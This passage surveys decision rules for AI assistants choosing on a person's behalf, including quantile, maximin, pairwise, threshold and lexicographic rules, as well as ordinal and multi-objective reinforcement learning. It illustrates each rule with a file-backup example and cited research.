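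If both sets of points are put on one line and labeled L and M, every order of the k − 1 Ls and k − 1 Ms is equally likely. L dominates if the Ms never outnumber the Ls when counting from the left. Finding the probability of this is the ballot problem, in which a given candidate in a tied election must never be behind during the count. With k − 1 votes for each candidate, the probability is 1/k. M is equally likely to dominate, so the chance that one lottery dominates the other is 2/k.

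A ranking of outcomes is enough to choose between two lotteries when one stochastically dominates the other, meaning that its chance of an outcome at or below any given rank is never higher and is sometimes lower. Suppose two lotteries, L and M, are drawn uniformly at random from all lotteries over three ranked outcomes. For each lottery, take the probability of getting the worst outcome and the probability of getting either of the two worst. Sorting these four probabilities from smallest to largest, and labeling each by its lottery, gives six equally likely orders. L dominates in LLMM and LMLM, M dominates in MMLL and MLML, and neither dominates in LMML and MLLM, so the chance that one lottery dominates the other is 2/3. This chance falls to 1/5 with ten outcomes and 1/50 with a hundred.

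Real options are not drawn at random, so dominance can be more or less common among them than the calculation suggests. If two tools differ only in reliability, one dominates the other. But once a person has uninstalled every tool that another tool dominates, dominance gives no way to choose between those that remain. The calculation also shows that if an agent distinguishes a hundred outcomes because the differences matter to the person, the ranking alone will settle few of its choices.

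### Maximin and quantiles

Maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome ranks highest. The slow tool can do no worse than B, while the other two might lose the files, so an assistant that follows maximin runs the slow tool. It would do so even if the fast tool failed only once in a million runs. Rostek (2010) remarks in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* that people who followed this rule would not invest or drive.

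Maximin's choice also depends on which remote possibilities the designer includes. In practice the slow tool would sometimes fail too. Once the assistant counts that chance, C is the worst outcome of every tool, so maximin ranks a tool that fails once in a million runs the same as one that fails half the time.

A quantile rule judges each lottery by a less extreme outcome. The designer chooses a number τ between 0 and 1. The assistant adds up the lottery's probabilities from the worst outcome upwards and judges the lottery by the outcome at which the total reaches τ. The median rule sets τ at 0.5. Rostek treats maximin as the lowest quantile. Under the median rule, the assistant picks the fast tool, whose median outcome is A. It would still pick that tool if the tool gave A with probability 0.51 and C with probability 0.49.

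A lower τ makes the assistant more cautious. It chooses the fast tool over the slow one whenever the fast tool's failure rate is below τ, whereas an expected-utility maximiser uses a threshold of 1 − u(B). For these two tools, a τ of 0.05 therefore reproduces Ann's choices and a τ of 0.5 reproduces Ben's, except when the failure rate equals τ. Rostek shows more generally that τ orders all quantile maximisers by their aversion to bad results. So the rule still requires one number describing how a person weighs risk, which the ranking cannot supply.

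The assistant then has to use the same τ for every choice. Suppose a new tool would finish one minute sooner than the slow tool but had a 4 per cent chance of losing the files. With τ at 0.05, the assistant would run it, because the total at C is only 0.04. Ann would accept up to a 5 per cent risk to have her backup a day sooner, but surely not a 4 per cent risk to save a minute. Unlike a utility scale, a quantile rule cannot record that the minute is worth much less than the day.

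One response is to let the tolerance vary with the outcome. The designer might allow a chance of 0.0001 for losing the files and 0.5 for a late backup. The assistant would then judge each lottery by the worst outcome whose running total reaches that outcome's own limit, and it would refuse to risk the files to save a minute. Chambers, Miller and colleagues (2025) derive rules of this type, called Λ-quantiles, from conditions based on stochastic dominance, and report that they appear in finance and political science. But these rules use more than the ranking, because a special limit for losing the files is a judgment about how bad that loss is. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) proves, under mild conditions, that a change in the numbers attached to outcomes preserves such a rule only if it leaves the limits unchanged.

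An ordinary quantile of a lottery stays at the same outcome when the outcomes are renumbered in the same order. Manski proves this by showing that renumbering does not change the outcome at which the cumulative probability reaches τ. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022) prove the converse in *One axiom to rule them all*. They consider rules that give each lottery a value on the same scale as its outcomes, and show that quantiles are the only such rules for which every continuous change of scale that never reverses the order changes the lottery's value in the same way as its outcomes.

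An even chance of 0 or 1 shows why an average fails. If a rule values this lottery at 0.5, then changing the scale so that 0.5 becomes 0.7, while 0 and 1 stay where they are, must change the value to 0.7. But neither prize has moved, so the lottery is the same and its value should be too. The same argument rules out every value except 0 and 1. In the rest of the proof, Fadina and colleagues turn one lottery into others by changing the scale, which shows that the rule must use the same τ for all of them.

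Quantile rules suit some tasks. A company that wants nearly every customer to have good service may care more about a quantile than about the average. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, mention that Amazon has reported using the 99.9 per cent quantile for its cloud services. Rostek notes that a quantile can be used when results are only grades or categories, and that a few extreme values do not distort it.

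Quantile rules also produce too many ties because they ignore the rest of the lottery. The median rule is indifferent between a fast tool that fails 10 per cent of the time and one that fails 40 per cent of the time, although the more reliable tool dominates. Manski suggests breaking ties with further quantiles. At τ = 0.25, the more reliable tool still gets A, while the other gets C. With enough further quantiles, the rule always prefers a dominating option.

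Manski also studied a simpler ordinal rule, which maximises the chance of reaching a fixed level of the ranking. If the target is that the files survive, the assistant runs the slow tool, and if the target is a backup today, it runs the fast one. This is the same as maximising expected utility with a utility of 1 for every outcome that meets the target and 0 for the rest, so the rule satisfies independence. However, it ignores differences among the outcomes that meet the target and among those that miss it, and someone has to choose the target.

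### The higher chance of the better result

The result of Fadina and colleagues covers rules that assign each lottery a value. An assistant can avoid this result by comparing lotteries in pairs. It imagines one independent draw from each lottery and picks the lottery more likely to give the better result, counting a tie as half a win for each. The fast tool beats the slow tool with probability 0.9, and would still win with probability 0.51 if its failure rate rose to 49 per cent. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built agents on this rule and acknowledged that such agents would accept a treatment that killed 49 per cent of patients if it succeeded for the rest.

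The table compares the choices that each rule makes between the fast and slow tools at three failure rates.

| Rule | Fast tool fails once in a million runs | Fails 10% of the time | Fails 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Quantile with τ = 0.05 | Fast | Slow | Slow |
| Median | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Higher chance of the better result | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Expected utility for Ann | Fast | Slow | Slow |
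| Expected utility for Ben | Fast | Fast | Fast |

In choices between a sure middle outcome and a gamble on the best and the worst, the median rule and the pairwise rule both work as though the middle outcome lay exactly halfway up the scale. That happens to be right for Ben, but an agent using either rule for Ann would choose a tool that loses her thesis almost half the time.

Unlike the median rule, the pairwise rule always prefers a dominating option to the option it dominates, but its choices can go in a circle. For example, suppose three dice each have three equally likely faces, and the numbers on them are places in a ranking of nine outcomes, with 9 the best. The first die has the faces 2, 4 and 9, the second has 1, 6 and 8, and the third has 3, 5 and 7.

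Any two of the dice can fall in nine ways, and each die beats the next in five of them. The first beats the second once with its 2, once with its 4 and three times with its 9. The second beats the third twice with its 6 and three times with its 8. The third beats the first once with its 3, twice with its 5 and twice with its 7. If all three dice are on offer, the rule ranks each one below another. An agent that could swap dice for a small fee would keep swapping in a circle, paying each time.

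The usual fix is to average each option's chances of beating each of the others, as the Borda score does. The averages always put the options in order, so an agent can choose the option with the highest. For the three dice, each average is one half. But the result depends on which options are available, as it did with near-copies of the backup tools. Adding an exact copy of the second die raises the first die's average to 14/27, the highest of the four, so the agent would choose the first die.

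### Plans and later choices

The median rule violates independence, since adding the same chance of a failed disk to both options can reverse their ranking. In the earlier example, the fast tool gives A with probability 0.51 and C with probability 0.49, and the rule ranks it above the slow tool. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the disk has already failed, the fast tool gives A with probability 0.459 and C with probability 0.541, so its median falls from A to C. The slow tool's median is still B, so the rule now ranks the slow tool higher.

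This matters when the assistant makes its choice in stages. Suppose it will check the disk before running a tool, and its preferred plan is to run the slow tool if the disk is intact. It finds the disk intact, which removes the 10 per cent chance of failure. The medians are now A for the fast tool and B for the slow one, so the assistant now prefers the fast tool. The plan already allowed for this result, so the assistant has no new reason to abandon it. If it switches, the lottery it faces, seen from the start, is the one with a median of C that it had rejected.

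An assistant that foresaw the switch might uninstall the fast tool before the check. Suppose this delays the backup by ten minutes. A backup ten minutes later than B still ranks above C, so the delay is preferable under the median rule. But the assistant could have avoided the delay by keeping to its plan. An expected-utility maximiser never faces this conflict, because the chance that the disk has already failed adds the same amount to the expected utility of both plans.

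The economist Peter Hammond generalised the point in 1988. He proved that agents who do not maximise expected utility are either inconsistent over time or not consequentialist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) reports. A consequentialist here chooses at each stage by looking only at the results that are still possible. The assistant that switches tools is inconsistent, but if it kept to its plan because it had made that plan, it would not be a consequentialist.

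Those who reject independence can accept the second description. Gilbert and Weng contrast an agent that chooses afresh at every stage with a resolute agent, which adopts the best plan at the start and sticks to it. They also mention a compromise, in which the agent seeks a plan that does reasonably well from the start and from every later stage. They prefer the resolute agent because choosing afresh can lead to dominated results. A person may find it hard to stay resolute, but a designer can give an agent a finished plan and no procedure for reconsidering it.

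Resoluteness has a drawback even when it is easy. After the check, the resolute assistant runs the slow tool because the disk might have failed, though it now knows that the disk is intact. An assistant that never faced that risk, but has the same tools, ranking and probabilities, runs the fast tool. Defenders of independence find it strange that the choice now should depend on a danger that has passed. A designer also has to say when the plan begins. If it begins when the owner switches the assistant on, every risk since that day can affect tonight's backup.

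The forum post *Median utility rather than mean?* proposes that the agent choose once among all the policies it could follow, committing permanently to the one with the best median result. According to the post, the independence axiom does not apply to a single choice, and the agent needs only a ranking of possible worlds.

The proposal prevents conflicts between plans and later choices. But independence is a condition on single choices, since it compares what an agent would choose from one pair of lotteries with what it would choose from another. Even under the proposal, adding a 10 per cent chance of disaster to every policy can change which policy the agent chooses.

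A ranking of whole worlds also contains far more information than a ranking of A, B and C. Suppose the assistant will make 100 separate backups. Always running the fast tool has a median result of 51 early backups and 49 losses, while always running the slow tool gives 100 late backups. To compare these results, the assistant has to know whether Ann thinks 51 days saved make up for 49 lost files. If each backup counts separately and equally for her, her answer shows whether B lies above or below 0.51 on her utility scale.

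Another approach works backwards from the last choice. Luciano de Castro and Antonio Galvao published a dynamic model of this kind in 2019, one of several later studies of quantile preferences that Fadina and colleagues list. The assistant first finds the median of each option it will have after the check, and then takes the median of those medians. If the disk is intact, it will run the fast tool, which has a median of A. At the start it therefore treats its plan as a 0.9 chance of A and a 0.1 chance of C, which also has a median of A. The assistant needs no special resolve to keep to this plan, but the plan is more likely than not to end with the files lost, so the median result for the evening as a whole is bad for the owner.

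Manski was willing to call behaviour rational if it fits some ordering of lotteries and respects dominance, even if it violates independence. He thought of expected utility as one model among several. His position allows the median rule but excludes the pairwise rule, whose cycles fit no ordering. It leaves open whether an agent acting on someone's behalf follows that person's own ordering.

### Agents that learn from ranked results

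Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Usually, a designer assigns a numerical reward to each result, and the agent learns a policy that maximizes expected total reward. The rewards must be cardinal, so the designer has to make them up if nobody has measured them. Several researchers have replaced expected reward with an ordinal rule, which uses only the ranking of results. Their experiments are old and used small problems, so they show how such agents work but provide little evidence about current systems.

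Gilbert and Weng trained an agent to maximise the τ-quantile of ranked final results. Their algorithm sets a target level in the ranking, gives a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise, and learns the policy that succeeds most often. It raises the target if the chance of success is at least 1 − τ and lowers the target otherwise. These changes are slow enough for the policy to adapt. The target settles at the highest level that some policy can reach with probability 1 − τ, which is the best achievable τ-quantile.

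The rule was tested on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, in which a contestant can leave with the money won so far or risk most of it on a harder question. With τ at 0.3, the target settled at about the fourth level, which the agent could reach about 70 per cent of the time. Under this rule, how badly the agent does in the other 30 per cent does not affect its choices.

Joppen and Fürnkranz's agent compares actions by their average chance of producing a higher-ranked result than the other actions. It estimates these chances from how often each ranked result has followed each action. It then adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried and chooses the action with the highest total.

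One experiment simulated medical treatments, with 500 treatment decisions in each run. A strong treatment gave perfect health with probability 0.8 and death with probability 0.2. A worse treatment reversed those odds. A mild treatment always gave a wellbeing of 0.7, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health, and leaving the patient untreated gave 0.6. With each agent at the setting where it achieved its highest average wellbeing, the ordinal agent caused about 84 deaths per run and a conventional agent about 80.

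Both rules favour the strong treatment. It has the highest average wellbeing, at 0.8, and it gives a better result than the mild treatment 80 per cent of the time. A designer who found the deaths unacceptable could lower the value the conventional agent gives death. At −1, the strong treatment's average would fall to 0.6, below the mild treatment's 0.7. This change would not affect the ordinal agent, because death is already at the bottom of its ranking. Joppen and Fürnkranz instead built a version that compares deaths before anything else, and at the same setting it caused fewer than 5 deaths per run.

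Ignoring distances can also help. In a game where a character has to jump over deadly gaps, a conventional agent may not move, because a few deaths pull down the average value of jumping. Joppen and Fürnkranz compared five agents on seven video games, with four computing budges for each game. The ordinal version of a standard search method had an average rank of 1.6, compared with 2.5 for the conventional version. The conventional version divided its scale equally among losing, playing on and winning, and they say that a better scale would probably improve its results. The ranking therefore did better than one arbitrary scale, but a scale measured from someone's preferences might do better than either.

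In *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) applied the same rule to agents that use neural networks. One task was to swing a jointed arm above a line. After 1,000 attempts, the ordinal agent and a conventional agent with the original rewards both succeeded almost every time. When the researchers subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and divided the results by 100, the conventional agent's success rate fell to about 60 per cent.

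That change altered only the zero and the unit, so it would not affect an expected-utility maximiser's choice between two gambles on single rewards. It can matter here because the agent collects a reward at every step and attempts differ in length, and because very small rewards can slow down learning. Neither problem affected the ordinal agent, which makes it easier to train when nobody has tuned the rewards. The experiment did not test whether a ranking contains enough information to choose between gambles on a person's behalf.

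## Strict priorities among goals

One of Joppen and Fürnkranz's treatment agents compared deaths before anything else. It followed a strict priority, a rule by which a lower goal counts only when the options tie on every higher goal. Such a rule is also called "lexicographic" because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then, among words that share it, by the second.

Many people hold moral views that put some goals strictly above others. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, discusses the view that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one death, which some philosophers regard as common sense. Designers of AI agents have a practical reason to care about such priorities, because, as Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, it is hard to write a single numerical reward under which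 an agent never gains by neglecting an important goal for a lesser one. Ann might likewise want an assistant that never sacrifices her files to work faster.

### Utilities with several entries

Hausner's theorem of 1954 keeps the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms of completeness, transitivity and independence but drops continuity, which strict priorities violate. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates the theorem as follows. Preferences between lotteries satisfy these three axioms if and only if each outcome can have a list of utilities (u₁, u₂, …, u_d) such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L has the higher expected utility at the first entry where their expected utilities differ. The list is finite if there are finitely many outcomes. With one entry, this is the vNM theorem.

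In the backup example, suppose losing the files has utility (−1, 0), a backup tomorrow has (0, 0) and a backup today has (0, 1). Averaging each entry gives (0, 0) for the slow tool, (−0.05, 0.5) for the hybrid and (−0.1, 0.9) for the fast tool. The first entry is minus the chance of losing the files, and the second is the chance of a backup today. The slow tool has the highest first entry, so the second entry doesn't affect the choice.

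Strict priorities remove only the need for an exchange rate between the two goals. The designer still needs cardinal utilities, because each entry is an expected value. Suppose a backup next week is also possible, and the assistant has two tools that never lose files, so they tie on the first entry. One finishes tomorrow for certain, and the other has an even chance of finishing today or next week. To choose between them, the assistant has to know where "tomorrow" lies between "next week" and "today" on Ann's scale, and it would have to ask her about gambles to find out. The higher goal needs a scale too if there is more than one way to fail at it, such as losing one folder or losing the whole disk.

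Hausner's theorem also shows how far the numbers are a matter of convention. With two entries, the utilities v represent the same preferences as u exactly when

v₁ = a·u₁ + b and v₂ = c·u₂ + k·u₁ + d,

where a and c are positive and b, d and k can be any numbers. The first entry is an ordinary interval scale. The second can also absorb any multiple of the first, because it matters only when two lotteries have equal first entries, and k·u₁ then adds the same amount to both. For example, setting k to −50 and leaving everything else alone changes the utilities of losing the files from (−1, 0) to (−1, 50), and no choice changes. The second entry for a lost file therefore contains no information about how the loss compares with a delay. In a longer list, each entry can absorb multiples of all the entries before it.

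Using an infinite penalty for the worst outcome instead of a list fails when every option carries some risk of that outcome. Smith gives the example of a doctor choosing between three equally effective drugs for a disease that is fatal if untreated. The first drug kills the patient with probability 0.2, the second with probability 0.01, and the third almost never. If a death has a utility of minus infinity, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the doctor may give any of them. With lists, the first two drugs have expected utilities of (−0.2, 0) and (−0.01, 0), and the third is better than both.

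### The smallest difference in risk decides

Hausner's theorem does not determine how many entries an agent needs. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which two are enough. Their "Safety First" axiom concerns an outcome o† so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. For any lotteries p and q over the other outcomes, and any ε above 0,

εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q.

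If the agent also satisfies continuity among the other outcomes, and the remaining axioms everywhere, it prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance of avoiding o†. When the chances are equal, it compares the lotteries by their expected utility given that o† is avoided.

Safety First covers only comparisons with a risk-free option, but independence extends it to options that all carry some risk. Suppose one tool has a 1.0-in-a-million chance of losing the files and another has a 0.9-in-a-million chance. Both tools share a 0.9-in-a-million risk, so by independence that risk cannot affect the preference between them. This leaves a choice between a lottery with no risk of loss and one with a risk of roughly 0.1 in a million, and by Safety First the assistant prefers the lottery with no risk. The argument does not depend on the tools' speed, so the assistant would run the safer tool even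 if it took a year longer (assuming nothing else could happen to the files in the meantime).

Under strict priorities, a lower goal matters only when options tie exactly on every higher goal, which is rare. For example, an assistant that ranks safety above speed and estimates failure rates from logs will hardly ever find two tools with exactly the same rate. It will therefore almost always ignore speed, and when two tools are about equally safe, its choice will depend on errors in its estimates.

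Smith gives an everyday example of the same difficulty. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, even though the drive carries a tiny risk of killing someone. If avoiding deaths has strict priority over relieving headaches, they should stay at home, no matter how many friends have headaches.

### Risks that are acceptable one at a time

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that uncertainty creates a problem for absolutist moral theories, which forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. In their example, a skier poses a mortal threat to several people, and nobody can be sure whether he means to. An absolutist who forbids killing him if the threat is unintentional has to decide how likely it must be that he intends it before killing him is permissible. Huemer (2010) extended the argument in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*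 to any theory on which some reason outweighs every amount of some lesser good.

Huemer considers three answers to when a risk triggers the priority. If any risk triggers it, nearly everything is forbidden. Someone who must never break a promise, for example, can hardly do anything, because almost any act might break a promise he has forgotten. If only certainty triggers it, the priority almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining answer is that the priority applies once the risk reaches some threshold between these extremes.

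Thresholds cause trouble because small risks add up. Suppose the assistant may ignore risks of loss below 1 per cent, and Ann keeps her thesis on one disk and her letters on another. A quick backup of either disk has a 0.9 per cent chance of destroying the disk's contents. Each backup is permitted, whether or not the assistant runs the other. But if it runs both, the chance of losing something is about 1.8 per cent, which is over the threshold.

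According to Huemer, this violates the plausible principle that if it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" are needed because some acts interfere with each other. For example, cutting either of two wires might make a bomb safe, but cutting both might set it off. The two backups do not interfere in this way.

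A defender of thresholds can reply that the limit applies to all the agent's actions taken together, so that running one quick backup uses up most of the allowance. Huemer answers with criminal trials. Suppose punishing an innocent person is absolutely forbidden above some level of risk, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that level. Over millions of trials, the courts will still almost certainly exceed the limit. If each juror has a separate allowance, the evidence needed to convict a defendant depends on which jurors have sat on earlier cases. The assistant would likewise have to grow more cautious every month, and someone would have to decide whether reinstalling it restored its allowance.

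Another reply applies the limit to the risk that each potential victim faces. Huemer imagines that this limit is 10 per cent for any innocent person, and that a soldier can end a war in either of two ways. Shooting the enemy leader's brother carries a 10.1 per cent chance of killing an innocent man, so the limit forbids it. Destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, is certain to kill a million innocent people. But each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of only 10 per cent, so the limit allows it.

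### Thresholds, bands and independence

A threshold violates independence even in a single choice. If the threshold is 1 per cent, the assistant ignores the fast tool's 0.9 per cent chance of failure and prefers that tool to the slow one. Now suppose there is also a 0.2 per cent chance that the disk has already failed. The total chance of loss with the fast tool rises to about 1.1 per cent, so the assistant switches to the slow tool, although the added risk is the same for both.

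Adding the same chance of success to both options can also reverse a choice. The assistant refuses to run the original fast tool, which fails 10 per cent of the time. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that another program has already made today's backup, in which case the choice of tool makes no difference. The fast tool's chance of loss falls to 0.5 per cent, so the assistant plans to run it. As under the median rule, it abandons the plan if it learns that the other program has not run.

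Smith develops a threshold rule in more detail, building on work by the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach. The agent discards every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and compares the expected utilities entry by entry. When new evidence arrives, the agent starts again from the full list of outcomes, so a risk it discarded earlier can count again.

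The rule's result can depend on how outcomes are described. In a pile of ten million pills, for example, one is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. With a threshold of one in five million, the agent may give a friend a pill, because the chance of poisoning is below the threshold. But if the agent treats picking each pill as a separate outcome, every outcome's probability is below the threshold, and discarding them all leaves nothing to compare. Smith proposes discarding outcomes that are abnormal instead of those that are improbable. Picking the poisoned pill is presumably no more abnormal than picking any other, so the agent could not ignore it, whereas a fatal crash on a short drive requires something to go wrong. A designer would then have to decide how abnormal each kind of failure is, which can't be determined from failure rates alone.

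In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) proposes giving outcomes a "duty value" as well as an ordinary value. The agent filters out acts whose expected duty value is too low, then picks the remaining act with the highest expected ordinary value. If the cut-off is fixed, adding the same danger to two acts can push only one of them below it, so this proposal also violates independence.

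A tolerance band applies to the difference in risk between two options, not to each option's own risk. Suppose the assistant treats two tools as tied on safety if their chances of loss differ by less than 1 percentage point, and then picks the faster one. Three tools have chances of loss of 0, 0.9 and 1.8 per cent, and each riskier tool is faster. The assistant prefers the second tool to the first and the third to the second, because the risks in each pair differ by only 0.9 points. But it prefers the first to the third, because their risks differ by 1.8 points, so its preferences form a cycle.

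Measuring the band from the safest available tool removes the cycle but makes the choice between two tools depend on which others are available. If only the second and third tools are available, the assistant runs the third. If the first is also available, the third falls outside the band, and the assistant runs the second. This rule also violates independence. If there is an even chance that another program has already made the backup, the difference between the first and third tools shrinks from 1.8 to 0.9 points, and the assistant's preference between them reverses.

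### Limiting what the lower goal can add up to

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) defends absolutism with ordinary expected utility theory. Smith explains that, in this approach, each further headache counts for less than the one before, and the total badness of any number of headaches stays below a limit that is less bad than a death.

Applied to the backup, n days of delay might cost 1 − (½)ⁿ. One day costs 0.5, two days cost 0.75, and no delay costs as much as 1. Let losing the files cost 1,000. Losing them for certain is then worse than any delay. The assistant will run a risk p of losing them to avoid a delay of n days if

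1,000·p < 1 − (½)ⁿ.

The agent will never take a risk of one in a thousand or more to avoid a delay, however long, but smaller risks can be worth taking. It will wait at most about 12 seconds to cut the risk from 1.0 to 0.9 in a million.

This gives the designer something like a threshold without violating any of the four axioms, because the agent has a single utility scale. The priority is strict between sure outcomes but not between gambles. The drawback is that later days of delay hardly count. If Ann has already waited ten days, all the delay still to come can lower utility by at most 0.001, and the assistant will take only risks below about one in a million to end it. Smith objects that the same reasoning, applied to headaches, implies valuing one person's wellbeing less than another's. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2024), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, grant that a bound of this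 kind produces well-behaved trade-offs, but argue that it creates many other problems. The limit and the rate at which the total loss approaches it are also arbitrary unless someone derives them from Ann's preferences, which would again require the designer to measure a scale.

### A large finite weight

Huemer thinks the most straightforward solution is to give the higher goal a finite weight, which can be very large. If a violation that is sure to happen counts for W, a violation with probability p counts for p × W. Running a risk twice then counts twice as much as running it once, so if each quick backup is worth its own risk, the two together are worth their combined risk.

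We can define the utility of each of the three backup tools as its chance of making a backup today minus the weight W times its chance of losing the files. Ben's utilities correspond to W = 1 and Ann's to W = 19. The table compares these two weights and one in between with strict priority.

| Tool | Strict priority | W = 1 (Ben) | W = 9 | W = 19 (Ann) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
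| Hybrid | (−0.05, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| Fast | (−0.1, 0.9) | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Best tool | Slow | Fast | Hybrid | Slow |

Ann's weight puts the three tools in the same order as strict priority does, even though she would accept a small enough risk to her files. Any weight above 10 gives this order.

In general, let δ be the smallest difference between two options' chances of violating the higher goal, leaving out exact ties. Let R be the largest difference between two options on the lower goal. Any weight above R/δ reproduces the ranking that strict priority gives. If two options differ on the higher goal, the safer one gains at least W·δ, which is more than the R it can lose on the lower goal. If they tie on the higher goal, the weighted terms cancel and the lower goal decides. (For the three tools, R/δ is 0.9/0.05, or 18. A weight just above 10 is already enough because the largest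 gain in speed does not coincide with the smallest difference in risk.)

Every finite set of options therefore has a finite weight that produces the same choices as strict priority. No single weight works for every set, because two options can be arbitrarily close in risk. But suppose the assistant rounds chances of loss to the nearest 0.1 in a million, and its tools never differ by more than a day in the time they take. Any weight above 10 million days then produces the same choices as strict priority, including waiting a day to reduce the risk by 0.1 in a million. With a weight of 100,000 days, the assistant would wait only about 14 minutes for the same reduction. A designer who finds the day-long wait absurd should choose the smaller weight, and has the same reason to reject strict priority.

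The best argument for strict priority is that it protects the higher goal from mistakes about the lower one. Suppose a programmer records time saved in milliseconds instead of days. Saving a day then counts for 86.4 million, enough to outweigh the certain loss of the files, which has a weight of 10 million. Under strict priority, no number in the second entry can affect a choice that the first entry has settled. But strict priority also makes errors in the first entry more serious, because an error of one in a billion in an estimated chance of loss can outweigh any saving of time.

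### Agents that learn strict priorities

Reinforcement learning agents can learn strict priorities if the designer gives them a separate reward for each goal. Researchers published such a method in 1998. Skalse and colleagues later generalised it and proved that their versions converge on the right policy under certain conditions.

In the simplest version, the agent stores one estimate per goal for each action in each state. The estimate predicts the total reward for that goal if the agent takes the action and then follows its policy, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. To choose an action, the agent first keeps the actions whose estimate for the first goal is within a tolerance τ of the best. Among these, it keeps the actions within τ of the best for the second goal, and so on down the list. It also tries random actions, less often as training goes on.

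After each action, the agent moves its estimate for every goal towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. For the lower goals, "best" means the best of the actions that the higher goals permit. Otherwise the estimates would include rewards from actions the agent will never take, such as the speed gained by running a tool that the first goal rules out.

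The tolerance is needed because learned estimates hardly ever tie exactly. To guarantee that the agent learns the strict priority, τ must be smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions, which nobody knows in advance. For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee: in the long run, the agent falls short on the first goal by at most

τ/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.99, the total shortfall can be 100 times the tolerance. If the first reward is −1 for losing the files, a tolerance of 0.001 could raise the discounted chance of loss by 10 percentage points. As in Huemer's problem, each step gives up an acceptable amount of safety, but the losses add up. The guarantee covers only the policy at the end of training, so the agent may still lose files while it learns.

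Skalse and colleagues' other method adjusts the policy directly. It improves the first goal, then improves the second more slowly, with a penalty whenever the first falls too far. The penalty's size rises and falls during training. At any moment, the method follows a weighted sum of the goals with finite weights, so it reaches a strict priority by adjusting the exchange rate between the goals.

### Why thresholds cause trouble over several steps

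Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that stop trying to improve on a goal once they reach a set level of it. They distinguish a threshold, such as arriving within 30 minutes, from a slack, such as taking at most 20 per cent longer than the fastest possible trip.

Most methods that learn the values of actions rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This works if the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, but with a threshold it can. Suppose the assistant may run a total risk of 1 per cent this evening and has two backups to make. Whether it may use a quick tool for the second depends on how much risk it took with the first. The disk is in the same state either way, so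 no single value for that state can be right.

A second problem appears even when the agent receives the reward for the first goal only at the end. Tercan and Prabhu describe a small maze where the first goal is to reach the exit and the second is to avoid penalty squares. A sensible agent would take a four-move detour around the penalty. But if γ is 0.9 and the exit is worth 1, the last move has a value of 1 and the move before it at most 0.9, so only the last move reaches a threshold of 1. Everywhere else, the agent still tries to improve on its first goal, so it ignores the penalties and takes the shortest path. Without discounting, every move that leaves the exit reachable has a value of 1, so the agent treats its first goal as satisfied and may never leave the maze.

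Tercan and Prabhu's alternative changes the policy to make progress on the first unmet goal without undoing the goals already met, and it does not estimate the values of actions. In the maze experiment with the exit as the first goal, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. In another experiment, where avoiding penalties came first, 7 of 10 did. The method can handle cases where the older one fails, but not reliably.

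### Vector rewards without thresholds

Shakerinava and colleagues show that strict priorities alone do not cause these problems. They add a memorylessness axiom, which requires that past events not change the agent's preferences about the future unless they leave the agent indifferent to everything that follows. An agent with a risk allowance violates this axiom because its preferences depend on how much of the allowance it has used.

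With memorylessness and Safety First, the agent can calculate its utilities one event at a time. Let e be an event that neither ends the task nor causes the disaster, and let f be what follows it. Then

u₁(e, f) = u₁(f) and u₂(e, f) = (1 + u₁(f))·r(e) + γ(e)·u₂(f),

where r(e) is the reward for the event and γ(e) is its discount factor. A disaster has the utilities (−1, 0).

The first entry, u₁(f), is minus the chance of a disaster still to come, so 1 + u₁(f) is the chance of finishing safely. Suppose the assistant earns a reward of 2 for copying a folder, and then faces a future with a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a second entry of 3. With no discounting, the utilities of the whole sequence are −0.1 and 0.9 × 2 + 3 = 4.8. The reward of 2 is multiplied by 0.9 because a disaster would wipe out whatever the assistant had earned before it.

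Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the idea with a grid on which an agent has four moves. Leaving any of three coloured squares carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and the grey squares carry rewards. From the green square, the agent gives up a high reward on the right and goes left because that route is safer. From the red square, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right, where the total reward is higher. The agent needs two numbers for each route, the chance of safety and the expected reward, and no single number can replace them for rewards of every size.

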